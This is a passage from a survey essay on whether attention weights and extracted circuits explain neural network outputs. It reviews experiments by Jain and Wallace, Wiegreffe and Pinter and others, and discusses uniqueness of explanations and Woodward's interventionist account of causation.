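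Two methods may agree closely but reveal little about the model if both respond mostly to the input. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a 2018 experiment on image classifiers in which most of the gradient-based methods tested produced much the same image for a properly trained network as for one trained on random labels. Chaszczewicz adds that the result depends on the combination of method, model and task, so it doesn't discredit gradient-based methods in general.

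On BiLSTMs, the other measures of importance agree with each other, and the mixing of information across words explains why attention differs from them. Jain and Wallace's result therefore counts against reading a BiLSTM's attention heatmap as a ranking of words by importance. A low correlation on a transformer is much weaker evidence, since almost any measure would also correlate poorly with the others.

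### Classification, translation and question answering

Most of the early experiments used classifiers that read a single text. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argued that these classifiers are a poor test because they hardly need attention. The researchers compared ordinary models with models trained with equal attention weights. Equal weights lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point on SST and 42 points on SNLI. In translation, they lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 31.3 to 20.9 on one dataset.

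Vashishth and colleagues attribute the difference to what the attention weights depend on. In a single-text classifier, the score behind each weight depends only on the hidden state at that position and on constants fixed in training, so attention works like a gating unit, a common component that scales each input up or down. When there are two texts, the weights on one also depend on the other. In translation, they depend on what the model has written so far. Vashishth and colleagues infer that the weights reflect the model's reasoning in these tasks but not in single-text tasks.

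That inference is premature, because even if attention is only a gate, how far the gate opens can help explain a particular output. A model trained without learned attention weights may also do well by reaching its answers in a different way. On IMDB film reviews, training with equal weights lowered the score by 0.8 points, but imposing equal weights on a model that had already learned its own lowered it by 6.3. The trained model therefore did rely on its learned weights, even though a model trained without them performed nearly as well.

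How much a model needs attention depends on whether information has another route to the output, as well as on the task. In the classifier whose accuracy collapsed on SNLI, the final layer received only a weighted sum of the first sentence's hidden states, so the second sentence could affect the answer only through the attention weights. With equal weights, accuracy fell to about 34%, which is chance for three possible answers. Neely and colleagues used a BiLSTM whose final layer received information from both sentences directly, and equal weights reduced its accuracy on SNLI only from 80.7% to 80.4%.

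Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) report in their survey of the debate, *Is Attention Explanation?*, that attention seems to correlate with importance measures in translation and in tasks with two texts. The evidence from Vashishth and colleagues is narrower. They removed the input with the highest attention weight and compared the effect with that of removing a random input. The difference was substantial in these tasks and small in single-text ones. This tests only the top of the ranking. Jain and Wallace measured correlations across the whole ranking, and those for question answering were among their lowest. The two results are compatible if attention often gives the most important word the highest weight but ranks the rest badly, a possibility Jain and Wallace had left open.

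Bibal and colleagues also describe studies in which certain attention heads in BERT and GPT-2 consistently follow grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. These findings explain a general pattern in how a model processes language rather than a single output.

### The case for using saliency methods instead

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) argues that researchers who check attention against gradients could simply use the gradients when a developer wants to know which input words mattered most to a prediction. Input saliency methods are designed for that purpose and usually account for the whole computation from the words to the output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle. They are also easy to run, since a gradient takes about one line of code and one backward pass through the network. Even in translation,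 where researchers first visualized attention, a 2019 study by Shuoyang Ding and colleagues found that saliency methods matched words with their translations better than attention did.

Bastings and Filippova distinguish saliency from sensitivity. The plain gradient at a word's vector measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the vector changed. Multiplying the gradient by the vector estimates saliency, which is how much the word contributed to the output. Integrated gradients improve on this estimate by averaging the gradient over steps from a blank input to the real one, which helps when the output has leveled off and the gradient at the real input is close to zero. Jain and Wallace's gradient score equals gradient times input without the sign, so it is a saliency measure.

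Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out exactly what attention omits in a simplified transformer with one layer. Let uₜ be the result of applying the final layer to the value vector at position t, which corresponds to the output score in the recurrent classifier. For a long text with no repeated words and a model with one head, the LIME score of the word at t is approximately:

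(3/2) · (αₜuₜ − α′ₜu′ₜ)

Here α′ₜ and u′ₜ are the weight and score that the position would have if placeholders replaced all the words. The gradient also contains αₜ as a factor, multiplied by terms that depend on the value vectors and the final layer. Both measures therefore rise and fall with attention, other things being equal, which explains some of the correlation. But if uₜ is zero, the attention weight drops out of the LIME formula however large it is. Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't show whether a word raised or lowered the output.

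The proof covers only one layer. Lopardo and colleagues also tried a six-layer classifier on a single review. The correlation between LIME scores and the average attention in the first layer was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores. One review can't establish much, but the result fits the idea that attention contains part of the information in a saliency score but not the direction.

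Bibal and colleagues reply to Bastings and Filippova that models learn attention anyway, so it would be useful if attention also explained their outputs without extra tools. This is a reason to hope that attention explains outputs, but it isn't evidence that it does. Bastings and Filippova accept that studying what attention heads do can be useful, and they concede that a list of scores for separate words is an explanation only in a very narrow sense.

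### Attention in language models

Saliency is harder to define for a large language model than for a classifier. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that one could explain the score of one token, the probability of a whole passage or whether the answer is correct, and that each choice can give different results. Integrated gradients also take an enormous amount of computation for a model with a trillion parameters. Even obtaining attention weights can now take extra computation, because efficient implementations such as FlashAttention never store the full set.

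Attention weights can still help predict importance if a model learns how to combine them. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a simple model to use attention weights to predict how removing parts of the input would affect the text a language model generates. The simple model performs about as well as a much more computationally intensive method that runs new removal experiments for every example. It does not account for interactions between tokens, and the paper calls attention an "imperfect proxy". It is also trained on the results of removal experiments, so the effect of removing text remains the standard, and attention is a way to estimate that effect with less computation.

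Raw attention weights can fail to explain even a large difference in behavior. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model by current standards, responds when told not to use a word. Each of the 2,500 prompts had a natural one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and included an instruction not to use it. The model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word in 624 cases.

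An obvious explanation is that naming the word draws the model's attention to it and away from "Do not". Rana measured the attention from the position where the answer begins, averaged over heads and layers. Among prompts where the model would otherwise have been very likely to give the forbidden answer, the results were:

| Share of attention on | When the model failed | When the model obeyed |
|---|---|---|
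| The forbidden word in the instruction | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| "Do not" | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| The question | 0.211 | 0.213 |

Across all the prompts, the forbidden word received more attention than "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. An earlier version of the paper had classified failures without checking how often the same patterns appeared in successes. A quantity with nearly the same value in both cases can't explain why the model failed on some prompts and obeyed on others. However, averages could hide a few heads that behave differently, and Rana did not examine heads separately.

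The output that the attention heads added to the hidden state did differ between successes and failures. In the last layer, for the same group of prompts, their combined output lowered the forbidden word's score by an average of 1.2 when the model obeyed and 0.8 when it failed. The multi-layer perceptron raised the score by 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures, a larger difference. Rana also replaced the hidden state in the late layers with the one from a run without the instruction. This raised the probability of the forbidden word by up to 0.38 in successes and lowered it by up to 0.15 in failures. Replacing only one layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10.

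## Whether an explanation must be the only one

Besides agreement with other measures, Jain and Wallace required that different attention weights lead to different outputs. To test this on the film review whose heatmap highlighted "waste", they kept the classifier's hidden states and final layer fixed and searched for other weights to replace the ones it had computed. They found a set that moved the emphasis from "waste" to unrelated words, mainly "was", but left the output at 0.01.

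They argued from this that neither heatmap explains the output. If the original heatmap shows that "waste" is responsible for the negative score, then by the same reasoning the new one shows that "was" is responsible. The two words cannot both be responsible, and the output is the same either way, so the output gives no reason to prefer one heatmap over the other.

This argument assumes that an explanation must rule out its alternatives. The assumption also matters outside research on attention, because researchers who explain an output by a circuit or a group of neurons rarely show that no other circuit or group would explain it equally well.

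### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace needed one measure of how much an output changes and another of how much a heatmap changes. For outputs they used total variation distance (TVD), where i runs over the possible classes:

TVD(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = ½ Σᵢ |ŷ₁ᵢ − ŷ₂ᵢ|

With two classes, this is just the change in the probability of either one. For attention weights they used Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each set of weights with the average m of the two:

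JSD(α₁, α₂) = ½ Σₜ α₁ₜ ln(α₁ₜ/mₜ) + ½ Σₜ α₂ₜ ln(α₂ₜ/mₜ)

It is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, when no word gets weight in both sets.

In the permutation test, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in output, which was 0.006 for the film review. Shuffling hardly changed the output even in many texts where one word had a very high weight. The main exception was a set of hospital records from patients with diabetes, where shuffling often changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records are nearly conclusive, so the classifier has to attend to them.

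For each text, the adversarial test in "Attention is not Explanation" looked for the attention weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For a large share of texts, it found weights whose Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) from the originals was close to the maximum. The diabetes patients' records were again an exception.

The same tests distinguish Model A from Model B, even though their heatmaps for "film was dreadful" are identical. Swapping the weights of "film" and "dreadful" changes the three weights from (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a JSD of 0.25.

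| | Output, original weights | Output, swapped weights | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.041 | 0.389 | 0.348 |
| Model B | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.005 |

In Model B, all three output scores lie between −3.2 and −3, so no choice of attention weights could move the output by more than 0.006. In Model A, the output stays within 0.01 of its original value only if the weight on "dreadful" is between about 0.65 and 0.76. "Film" and "was" can share the rest in any proportion. So Model A's heatmap isn't unique either, but every heatmap that gives nearly the same output emphasizes "dreadful".

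Any text of three or more words has infinitely many alternative heatmaps that give exactly the same output. A text of T words has T weights, which must add up to 1 and give the same weighted sum of output scores. These two constraints leave at least T − 2 of the weights free to vary, so finding an alternative reveals nothing about a model. It is informative that the alternatives can be so different, and even more informative that random ones often work. The permutation test is therefore better evidence than the adversarial test, which reports only the most extreme case that a search could find.

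Neither test measures the effect of a word itself. In the version of Model B whose scores carry over from "dreadful", swapping the attention weights changes almost nothing, so the weight on "dreadful" was not responsible for the output. The word itself was responsible, since deleting it changes the output by 0.459.

### "An" explanation and "the" explanation

Later in 2019, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the evidence about correlations convincing but made two objections to the argument from uniqueness.

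"Attention is not not Explanation" also objects more generally that people use attention as *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, and that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first false. The final layer could have reached the same output from many different weightings, but the model computed a particular one. Similarly, a customer who could have paid by card may still have paid in cash.

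This is right as far as it goes, but what something explains depends on which alternative the outcome is compared with. Paying in cash explains why the customer has less cash than before, but not why the bill is settled rather than unpaid, if the card would have settled it too. In the same way, Model B's weights explain how much each position contributed to the weighted sum, but not why the output was negative rather than positive. Every possible set of weights gives a negative output, so the weights made no difference to the sign, and this would be true even if nobody had produced a rival heatmap.

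Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that attention weights are not independent of the rest of the model. A component trained together with the rest of the model computes them from the hidden states. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and chose new weights separately for each text. They did not show that any model would produce those weights, and they acknowledged that the weights might be very unlikely under the model's own attention component. This raises a further question about causal tests, namely whether replacing the weights this way is a fair intervention.

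Jain and Wallace also foresaw part of the first objection. They noted that an output may have several plausible explanations, for instance when either of two passages is enough to settle the answer. They thought a model should then highlight all of them, but accepted that others might be satisfied with one sufficient explanation.

### Four further tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on BiLSTM classifiers with two possible answers. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

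They retrained each classifier with equal attention weights. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records, from 0.938 to 0.899 on the anemia records and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb reviews. It fell by less than 0.01 on SST sentences and two sets of news texts. They dropped the news texts from the later tests, reasoning that attention can't explain much where a model doesn't need it. But the similar experiment by Vashishth and colleagues showed that a classifier can rely on its learned weights even when another does well without them.

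They trained eight classifiers that differed only in their random starting parameters and compared the heatmaps to see how much variation is normal. The heatmaps were surprisingly similar on SST but varied a lot for records of patients without diabetes, so Jain and Wallace's very different heatmaps for those records are less remarkable. This is a useful baseline for what training tends to produce, but it compares heatmaps from different models, while Jain and Wallace compared alternative heatmaps within one model.

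Researchers trained a simpler network that processes each word without access to its neighbors, and weighted its word vectors with attention weights from various sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| BiLSTM classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
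| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with the weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the BiLSTM's weights contain real information about which words matter. They do contain information about which words matter to the task, but a word can be useful to the simple network even if the BiLSTM took the same information from another position. The BiLSTM had also read the whole text before it assigned the weights, so their pattern could itself contain information about the answer.

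**A consistently trained adversary.** Instead of choosing new weights text by text, they trained a complete second model to imitate the outputs of the first while attending elsewhere. For each text, training minimized

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary, b is the original model, KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and λ sets how strongly training rewards a different heatmap. On IMDb, an adversary with an average JSD of 0.615 from the original differed from it in output by only 0.022 on average, and its F1 was 0.905. Even with λ at zero, the imitation was off by 0.011. On the diabetes records a JSD of 0.646 was more costly, and F1 dropped to 0.690.

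On SST and IMDb, the simple network did worse with the adversaries' weights than with equal weights. On the anemia records, it did as well with the adversary's weights as with the original weights, perhaps because that adversary had stayed closer to the original.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that consistent adversaries exist for some tasks, and thought this should give pause to anyone who expects attention to provide the one true account of how a model links inputs to outputs. They also accepted that uniqueness is a reasonable requirement for explanations meant to be faithful, though not for those that only have to be plausible. But they found that the text-by-text search had made the weights seem much easier to change than they are.

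They may even have conceded too much. The adversary is a different model with its own encoder, which may have learned to store information about "brilliant" at another word's position. Each heatmap could then be right about its own model. Neither this pair, which shares outputs, nor models A and B, which share a heatmap, gives two explanations of one model, because the models in each pair differ inside.

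### Attention weights that make no difference in a transformer

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that attention weights are not always identifiable, meaning that different weights can give exactly the same output from a single attention head. The output at each position is a weighted sum of value vectors, which have 64 dimensions in BERT. Keeping this sum the same imposes at most 64 equations on the weights, and requiring the weights to add up to 1 imposes one more. With more than 65 tokens, there are more weights than equations, so infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. For a text of 128 tokens, at least 63 of the weights can vary freely.

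In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected to this proof much as Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to Jain and Wallace. They point out that a head computes its weights from queries and keys, and that short key vectors limit which weights it can produce, so the head cannot produce some of the alternatives. They conclude that attention is more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues thought, but still not unique.

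Researchers can read the attention weights directly and don't have to infer them from the output, but the proof still matters because it shows that part of what they read has no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues remove that part and call the rest effective attention. On Wikipedia texts, it matched ordinary attention exactly below 64 tokens and diverged further as texts got longer. BERT's middle layers appear to attend strongly to the token that separates sentences, but this peak disappears in effective attention. A heatmap of the ordinary weights could have led someone to explain an output by something that could not have affected it.

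A drawback of effective attention is that some of its weights can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that restores uniqueness and keeps the weights positive and summing to 1.

### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

Circuits have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that nearly every candidate explanation could be listed. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers looked for explanations in two ways.

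1. They took every circuit in the network, ran it on its own and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate such as AND or OR. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations.
2. They started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps, including when someone intervened on those steps. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

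As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation with the first method. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because fewer neurons were left over, but not to one.

Some of the surplus arises because a network can have spare neurons and each neuron can be read in more than one way. Suppose a network has inputs x and y that are 0 or 1, and two neurons that each compute x + y. Let a be the average of the two neurons, and let the output be a − 2 · max(0, a − 1), which is 0, 1 and 0 when a is 0, 1 and 2. The network computes XOR. Each neuron can be read as OR if 1 and 2 both count as "on", or as AND if only 2 does. XOR is true when OR is true and AND is false, so one can read the first neuron as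 OR and the second as AND, or the other way round, and each additional spare neuron allows more readings.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way but name different algorithms or different locations. The two readings are incompatible by this definition, but both distort the same fact, that each neuron holds a sum, and they arise only because the method requires logic gates. Counting 45,500 explanations therefore does not mean that there are 45,500 contradictory theories of the network.

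### Rival explanations

Two explanations are rivals if they answer the same question about the same model, with the same contrast class, and cannot both be true. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) looked for such rivals using GPT-2 small and a well-studied task. The model is given the start of a sentence in which John and Mary visit a store and John hands a drink to somebody, and it should continue with "Mary". Mahale ran a circuit-finding library with thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and converted each circuit into a standard statement of where in the model the behavior arises and how many components it involves.

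Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a statement, 41% produced one attributing the behavior to many components, mainly in early layers, and 28% produced one attributing it to a few components, mainly in late layers. The statements from two randomly chosen combinations differed 73% of the time. This fell to 27% when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

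Mahale is concerned with audits. European law requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to document how they work, and a circuit is poor documentation if a second competent analyst would have reported a different one. Mahale proposes that analysts file a claim only if it holds for a large share of defensible settings, such as 80%.

But many of these rival circuits are weak. About a third had only 10 connections, and accuracy across circuit sizes ranged from 0.51 to 0.95. Guessing between the two names would give about 0.5. A circuit that does little better than guessing doesn't explain the behavior, so it doesn't compete with one that does. The 27% is better evidence of competing explanations than the 73%, although it also includes the smallest circuits.

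### Partial explanations that are compatible

Two explanations may also both be true because each gives part of the answer. Jain and Wallace claim that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible, which is plausible for those words but would not be for "dreadful" and "awful" in the same review, where either word might be enough.

Yavuz (2026) found something similar inside language models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*. The study used two-step questions, such as one that requires going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to its capital. While a small model answered such a question, Yavuz overwrote the values of 12 selected neurons with their values from a question about the first step alone. The model then often gave the intermediate answer, "France", instead of "Paris". Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

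Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The full group was rarely necessary, and often two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Such pairs existed for 3 of the 10 questions on which the full group changed the answer in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. They were more common when the model had been less confident in the correct answer (13 of 15 questions, against 4 of 13 when it was more confident), although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

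The neurons' effects roughly added up, somewhat like votes. If a motion passes by a wide margin, different groups of supporters could each have supplied a majority, and no single group is the only reason it passed. Requiring an explanation to be unique would mean rejecting every account that names one of these groups. It would be better to accept each account as partial and object only if someone presents it as complete.

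### One explanation described twice

Explanations can also look different while describing the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia research models for a task of copying a token from earlier in a sequence. They changed only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, which many researchers would take as a sign of different mechanisms.

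The circuits were interchangeable. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of their performance. Swapping hidden states between runs with rare and common tokens made no reliable difference. Even repeated extractions with equally common tokens gave different circuits. The extraction method deletes connections one at a time, and when several are redundant, small chance differences determine which ones remain.

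Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that the rules used different components in six of the transformers. In those six, the tests detected differences in both the circuits and the computations.

Mahale's circuits were not interchangeable in this way. The overlap in which sentences they got right was close to chance. The two studies are compatible, since Bayat Makou and colleagues used one extraction method throughout and Mahale varied nearly everything. Together they show that we can't tell whether two circuits are rivals from a difference in structure alone, and have to test what each one does.

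### Deciding whether two interpretations are equivalent

Sun and Toneva (2026) offer a general test for whether two interpretations are equivalent in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They define an interpretation as an algorithm that describes what a network does, and its implementations as all the networks it correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. Their algorithm estimates whether two models have equivalent interpretations without anyone having to write down either interpretation.

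1. Make a variant of each model by altering components that play no part in the behavior. The variant should have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Check whether each model's hidden states are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Two sets of hidden states count as similar if a linear transformation turns one into the other with little error.
3. Repeat many times. If the models' own variants always win, the score is 0. If they win only half the time, nothing distinguishes the two models, and the score is 1.

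Sun and Toneva first tried this on hand-built transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 once. They used six algorithms, four based on sorting and two based on counting, with 100 implementations of each. Scores were high for models with the same algorithm, and averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task with John and Mary, scores averaged at least 0.73 within both the GPT-2 and Pythia model families but averaged 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

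The definition depends on which ways of matching an algorithm to a network are allowed. Without restrictions, almost any network would count as implementing almost any algorithm. Someone must also know which components are irrelevant before making the variants. The comparison algorithm takes two models, so it can show that a small model and a large one share an explanation, but it can't be used to choose among the thousands of interpretations of one XOR network.

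### What could break a tie

When two explanations are real rivals and fit the evidence equally well, researchers need another reason to prefer one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, look for such reasons in the philosophy of science. They mention two teams that published inconsistent mechanisms for the same model, both apparently valid. Their framework lists virtues, properties supposed to make an explanation more likely to be true, and they consider three the most important for choosing between explanations.

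- **Simplicity** can mean how many entities the explanation mentions, how many bits it takes to write down given what is already known, or how short a program could generate it.
- **Fruitfulness** is the probability that the explanation gives to data that nobody had when they proposed it.
- **Being hard to vary**, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch, means that changing the details of an explanation makes it worse. Formally, the explanation is at a local maximum of log(accuracy) − complexity, where accuracy is the probability it gives to the known data.

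The last of these captures what was right in the argument from uniqueness. "The output was negative because attention fell on 'dreadful'" is easy to vary for Model B, since we can replace "dreadful" with "film", move the weights accordingly and predict the output just as well. For Model A, the same change ruins the prediction. An explanation can pass this test even if a completely different one exists, so the test is weaker than uniqueness. The definition should require a strict local maximum, though, because when all the neighboring explanations are equally good, each is technically at a local maximum.

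Simplicity is harder to defend, because its three measures can rank explanations differently and, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit, it's often unclear what counts as one entity. The choice of measure has practical effects. Sparse autoencoders describe a hidden state as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and researchers usually judge simplicity by how few items they use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that counting bits instead made the dictionary less likely to split into ever narrower items and made the resulting explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can do much to decide between explanations. They ask whether anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation.

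It's also unclear why the simpler of two explanations should be more likely to be true of a neural network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks generalize by finding regularities in their training data, so their internal structure should be compressible. This gives some support to simple explanations of behavior that generalizes well, but not of behavior that relies on memorized answers or a collection of unrelated shortcuts. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that no compact explanation exists for complicated tasks.

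The virtues can also conflict, most obviously when a more accurate explanation is more complicated. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend looking for explanations that cannot improve on one virtue without losing on another, but several explanations may meet that standard. They favor a method called compact proofs, which measures accuracy and simplicity together. Researchers use an explanation to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain value. Running the model on every possible input gives the exact value but takes an enormous amount of computation. A good explanation allows a much shorter proof that guarantees nearly the same value. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for large models.

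In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a stricter kind of faithfulness that requires an explanation to match a model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. They also argue that each model has a single ideal explanation in terms of its learned structure. Even if they're right, there may be many equally good ways to summarize that explanation.

Fruitfulness is the most promising tie-breaker because researchers can usually produce new data by intervening on the network. In the invented XOR network, when both inputs are 1, both neurons hold 2 and the output is 0. A researcher then changes the first neuron to 1. The output should stay at 0 if the first neuron is OR and the second is AND, and become 1 if the roles are reversed. The average of the two neurons is now 1.5 and the actual output is 0.5, so both readings are wrong. The account that treats the neurons as sums predicts this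 result exactly.

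## Whether changing the quantity changes the behavior

In the XOR network, overwriting one neuron ruled out two interpretations that had fit everything the network did on its own. Researchers call it an intervention when they set an internal quantity to a chosen value to see what changes downstream. One philosophical theory of explanation also depends on interventions. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argued that a successful explanation shows how the outcome depends on the factors it cites. With such an explanation, we can answer what he calls a what-if-things-had-been-different question, about how the outcome would have differed if those factors had been different.

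On this theory, birth control pills don't explain why a man who takes them doesn't get pregnant, because he wouldn't have got pregnant without them either. Likewise, "attention fell on 'dreadful'" explains a negative output only if different attention would have led to a different output. Grimsley and colleagues argue that nobody can change attention weights in the way the theory requires, even though anyone with the network can edit the weights and run it again.

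### Conditions for an intervention

Changing a cause should change its effect, but a change made in the wrong way can make something look like a cause when it isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives two examples. In the first, air pressure affects both a barometer's reading and the chance of a storm, so readings and storms are correlated although neither causes the other. If an experimenter sets the dial by hand to match the air pressure, the dial will still predict storms. In the second, patients given an inactive drug recover faster because of the placebo effect, so taking the drug is correlated with recovery although the drug itself does nothing.

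Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen* excludes such cases with four conditions. For an intervention on a variable X to reveal whether X affects an outcome Y:

1. The intervention must cause the value of X.
2. It must override the usual causes of X, so that X depends on the intervention alone.
3. It must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
4. It must not be correlated with any other cause of Y that acts by a route that bypasses X.

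The drug trial violates the third condition, and the experimenter who checks the air pressure violates the fourth. Philosophers call a change surgical if any effect it has on the outcome comes only through the variable it sets.

None of these conditions requires that a person be able to make the change. The moon's gravity causes the tides because the tides would change if something moved the moon, even though nobody can move it.

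### Direct and total effects

A light switch affects a lamp only through the current in the wire. If we turn the switch off and let the current stop, the lamp goes out, so the switch has a total effect on the lamp. If we turn it off while a battery keeps the current constant, the lamp stays on, so the switch has no direct effect.

Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, call X a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of its values, while all other variables in the system stay fixed. To measure a total effect, we intervene on X and let everything that depends on X respond. *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"* gives an example in which one neuron is a total cause of another's firing but not a direct cause. Whether a cause is direct also depends on how detailed the description is. For example,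 in a diagram that leaves out the current, a switch is a direct cause of a lamp going out.

### The argument that attention resists surgery

Grimsley and colleagues accept that the experiments on attention weights fit Woodward's theory in one respect. Jain and Wallace changed a variable, measured the output and drew a causal conclusion. Their objection is that such changes are never surgical. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

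1. A causal explanation requires surgical interventions.
2. An intervention is surgical only if every variable other than its target stays fixed.
3. Attention weights are part of a larger system, and earlier layers compute them, so nobody can change the weights and keep everything else fixed.
4. Therefore, attention weights cannot causally explain a model's output.

They illustrate the second premise with a diagram in which a variable D can affect another variable H only through intermediate variables. Changing D while holding those fixed does not change H, so they conclude that surgical intervention cannot explain the relation between D and H. They expect deep networks to be full of such relations.

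They therefore agree with the title "Attention is not Explanation" but not with Jain and Wallace's reasons for it. Adversarial heatmaps can't be dismissed for looking strange, because a strange-looking set of attention weights may still have a real causal relation to the output. In their view, attention fails as a causal explanation by definition, whatever the experiments find. They also warn that people who try to reverse a decision by acting on a false causal story will waste their effort.

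### Which variables have to stay fixed

The second premise is stricter than Woodward's conditions. The third and fourth conditions concern only causes that affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the target. Variables between the target and the outcome may change, and must change if the target affects the outcome through them. D is a total cause of H, just as the switch is a total cause of the lamp going out. If this didn't count as causation, hardly anything would have a causal explanation, because we can nearly always find a variable between a cause and its effect. Keeping every other variable fixed is the right test for the narrower question of whether a cause has a direct effect.

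The word "invariance" may have added to the confusion. Grimsley and colleagues use it for holding variables fixed, while Woodward uses it for a relation that still holds when someone changes the variables. For example, a spring keeps stretching in proportion to the weight on it as we add weight, until the load is too heavy.

Replacing the attention weights in the recurrent classifier is a surgical intervention by Woodward's standard. The hidden states have to stay fixed, because the network multiplies them by the weights, which gives them a route to the output that bypasses the weights. They do stay fixed, because they come before the weights and the computation runs in one direction. The weighted sum and the output come after the weights and are free to change.

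The same reasoning applies to a transformer. If a researcher overwrites the attention weights of one head in layer 5, the first four layers and the other heads in layer 5 stay the same. The outputs of later layers can change, and those changes are part of the total effect.

### Whether anyone can set the weights exactly

The third premise is also doubtful. Earlier layers normally determine the attention weights, but Woodward's second condition requires an intervention to override the usual causes, as someone does by moving a barometer's dial by hand. Grimsley and colleagues write that explanation is impossible unless we can manipulate, or hold constant, all the relevant variables. Researchers can do this with a neural network, though with little else in science. Millière and Buckner point out that neuroscientists cannot currently hope for such control over a brain. Even if nobody could set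 the weights, they could still have an effect, just as the moon affects the tides though nobody can move it.

A smaller objection is that changing selected weights does not change the output smoothly, especially when a model chooses between a few classes. But Woodward's conditions don't require smooth changes, and the probabilities behind the choice do change smoothly.

A better objection applies to changing a single weight. Attention weights add up to 1, so an experimenter who removes one usually scales up the others, which affect the output independently of the one removed. In Model B, for example, setting the weight on "dreadful" to zero moves the output from 0.041 to 0.289 if the other weights stay at 0.1 and 0.2, but only to 0.047 if they are scaled up. Scaling them up is a surgical change to the whole set of weights, but not to the weight on one word. Keeping them fixed changes only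 that word's weight, but gives the network a smaller weighted sum than any it received in training. Claims about the effect of one word's weight are therefore ambiguous, though the objection doesn't affect claims about the whole attention pattern.

### Whether the altered network is still the same model

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the model itself might never produce the substituted weights. This objection is distinct from that of Grimsley and colleagues, who treat it as a version of their own. An intervention can meet all four conditions and still show only what happens in circumstances that never arise.

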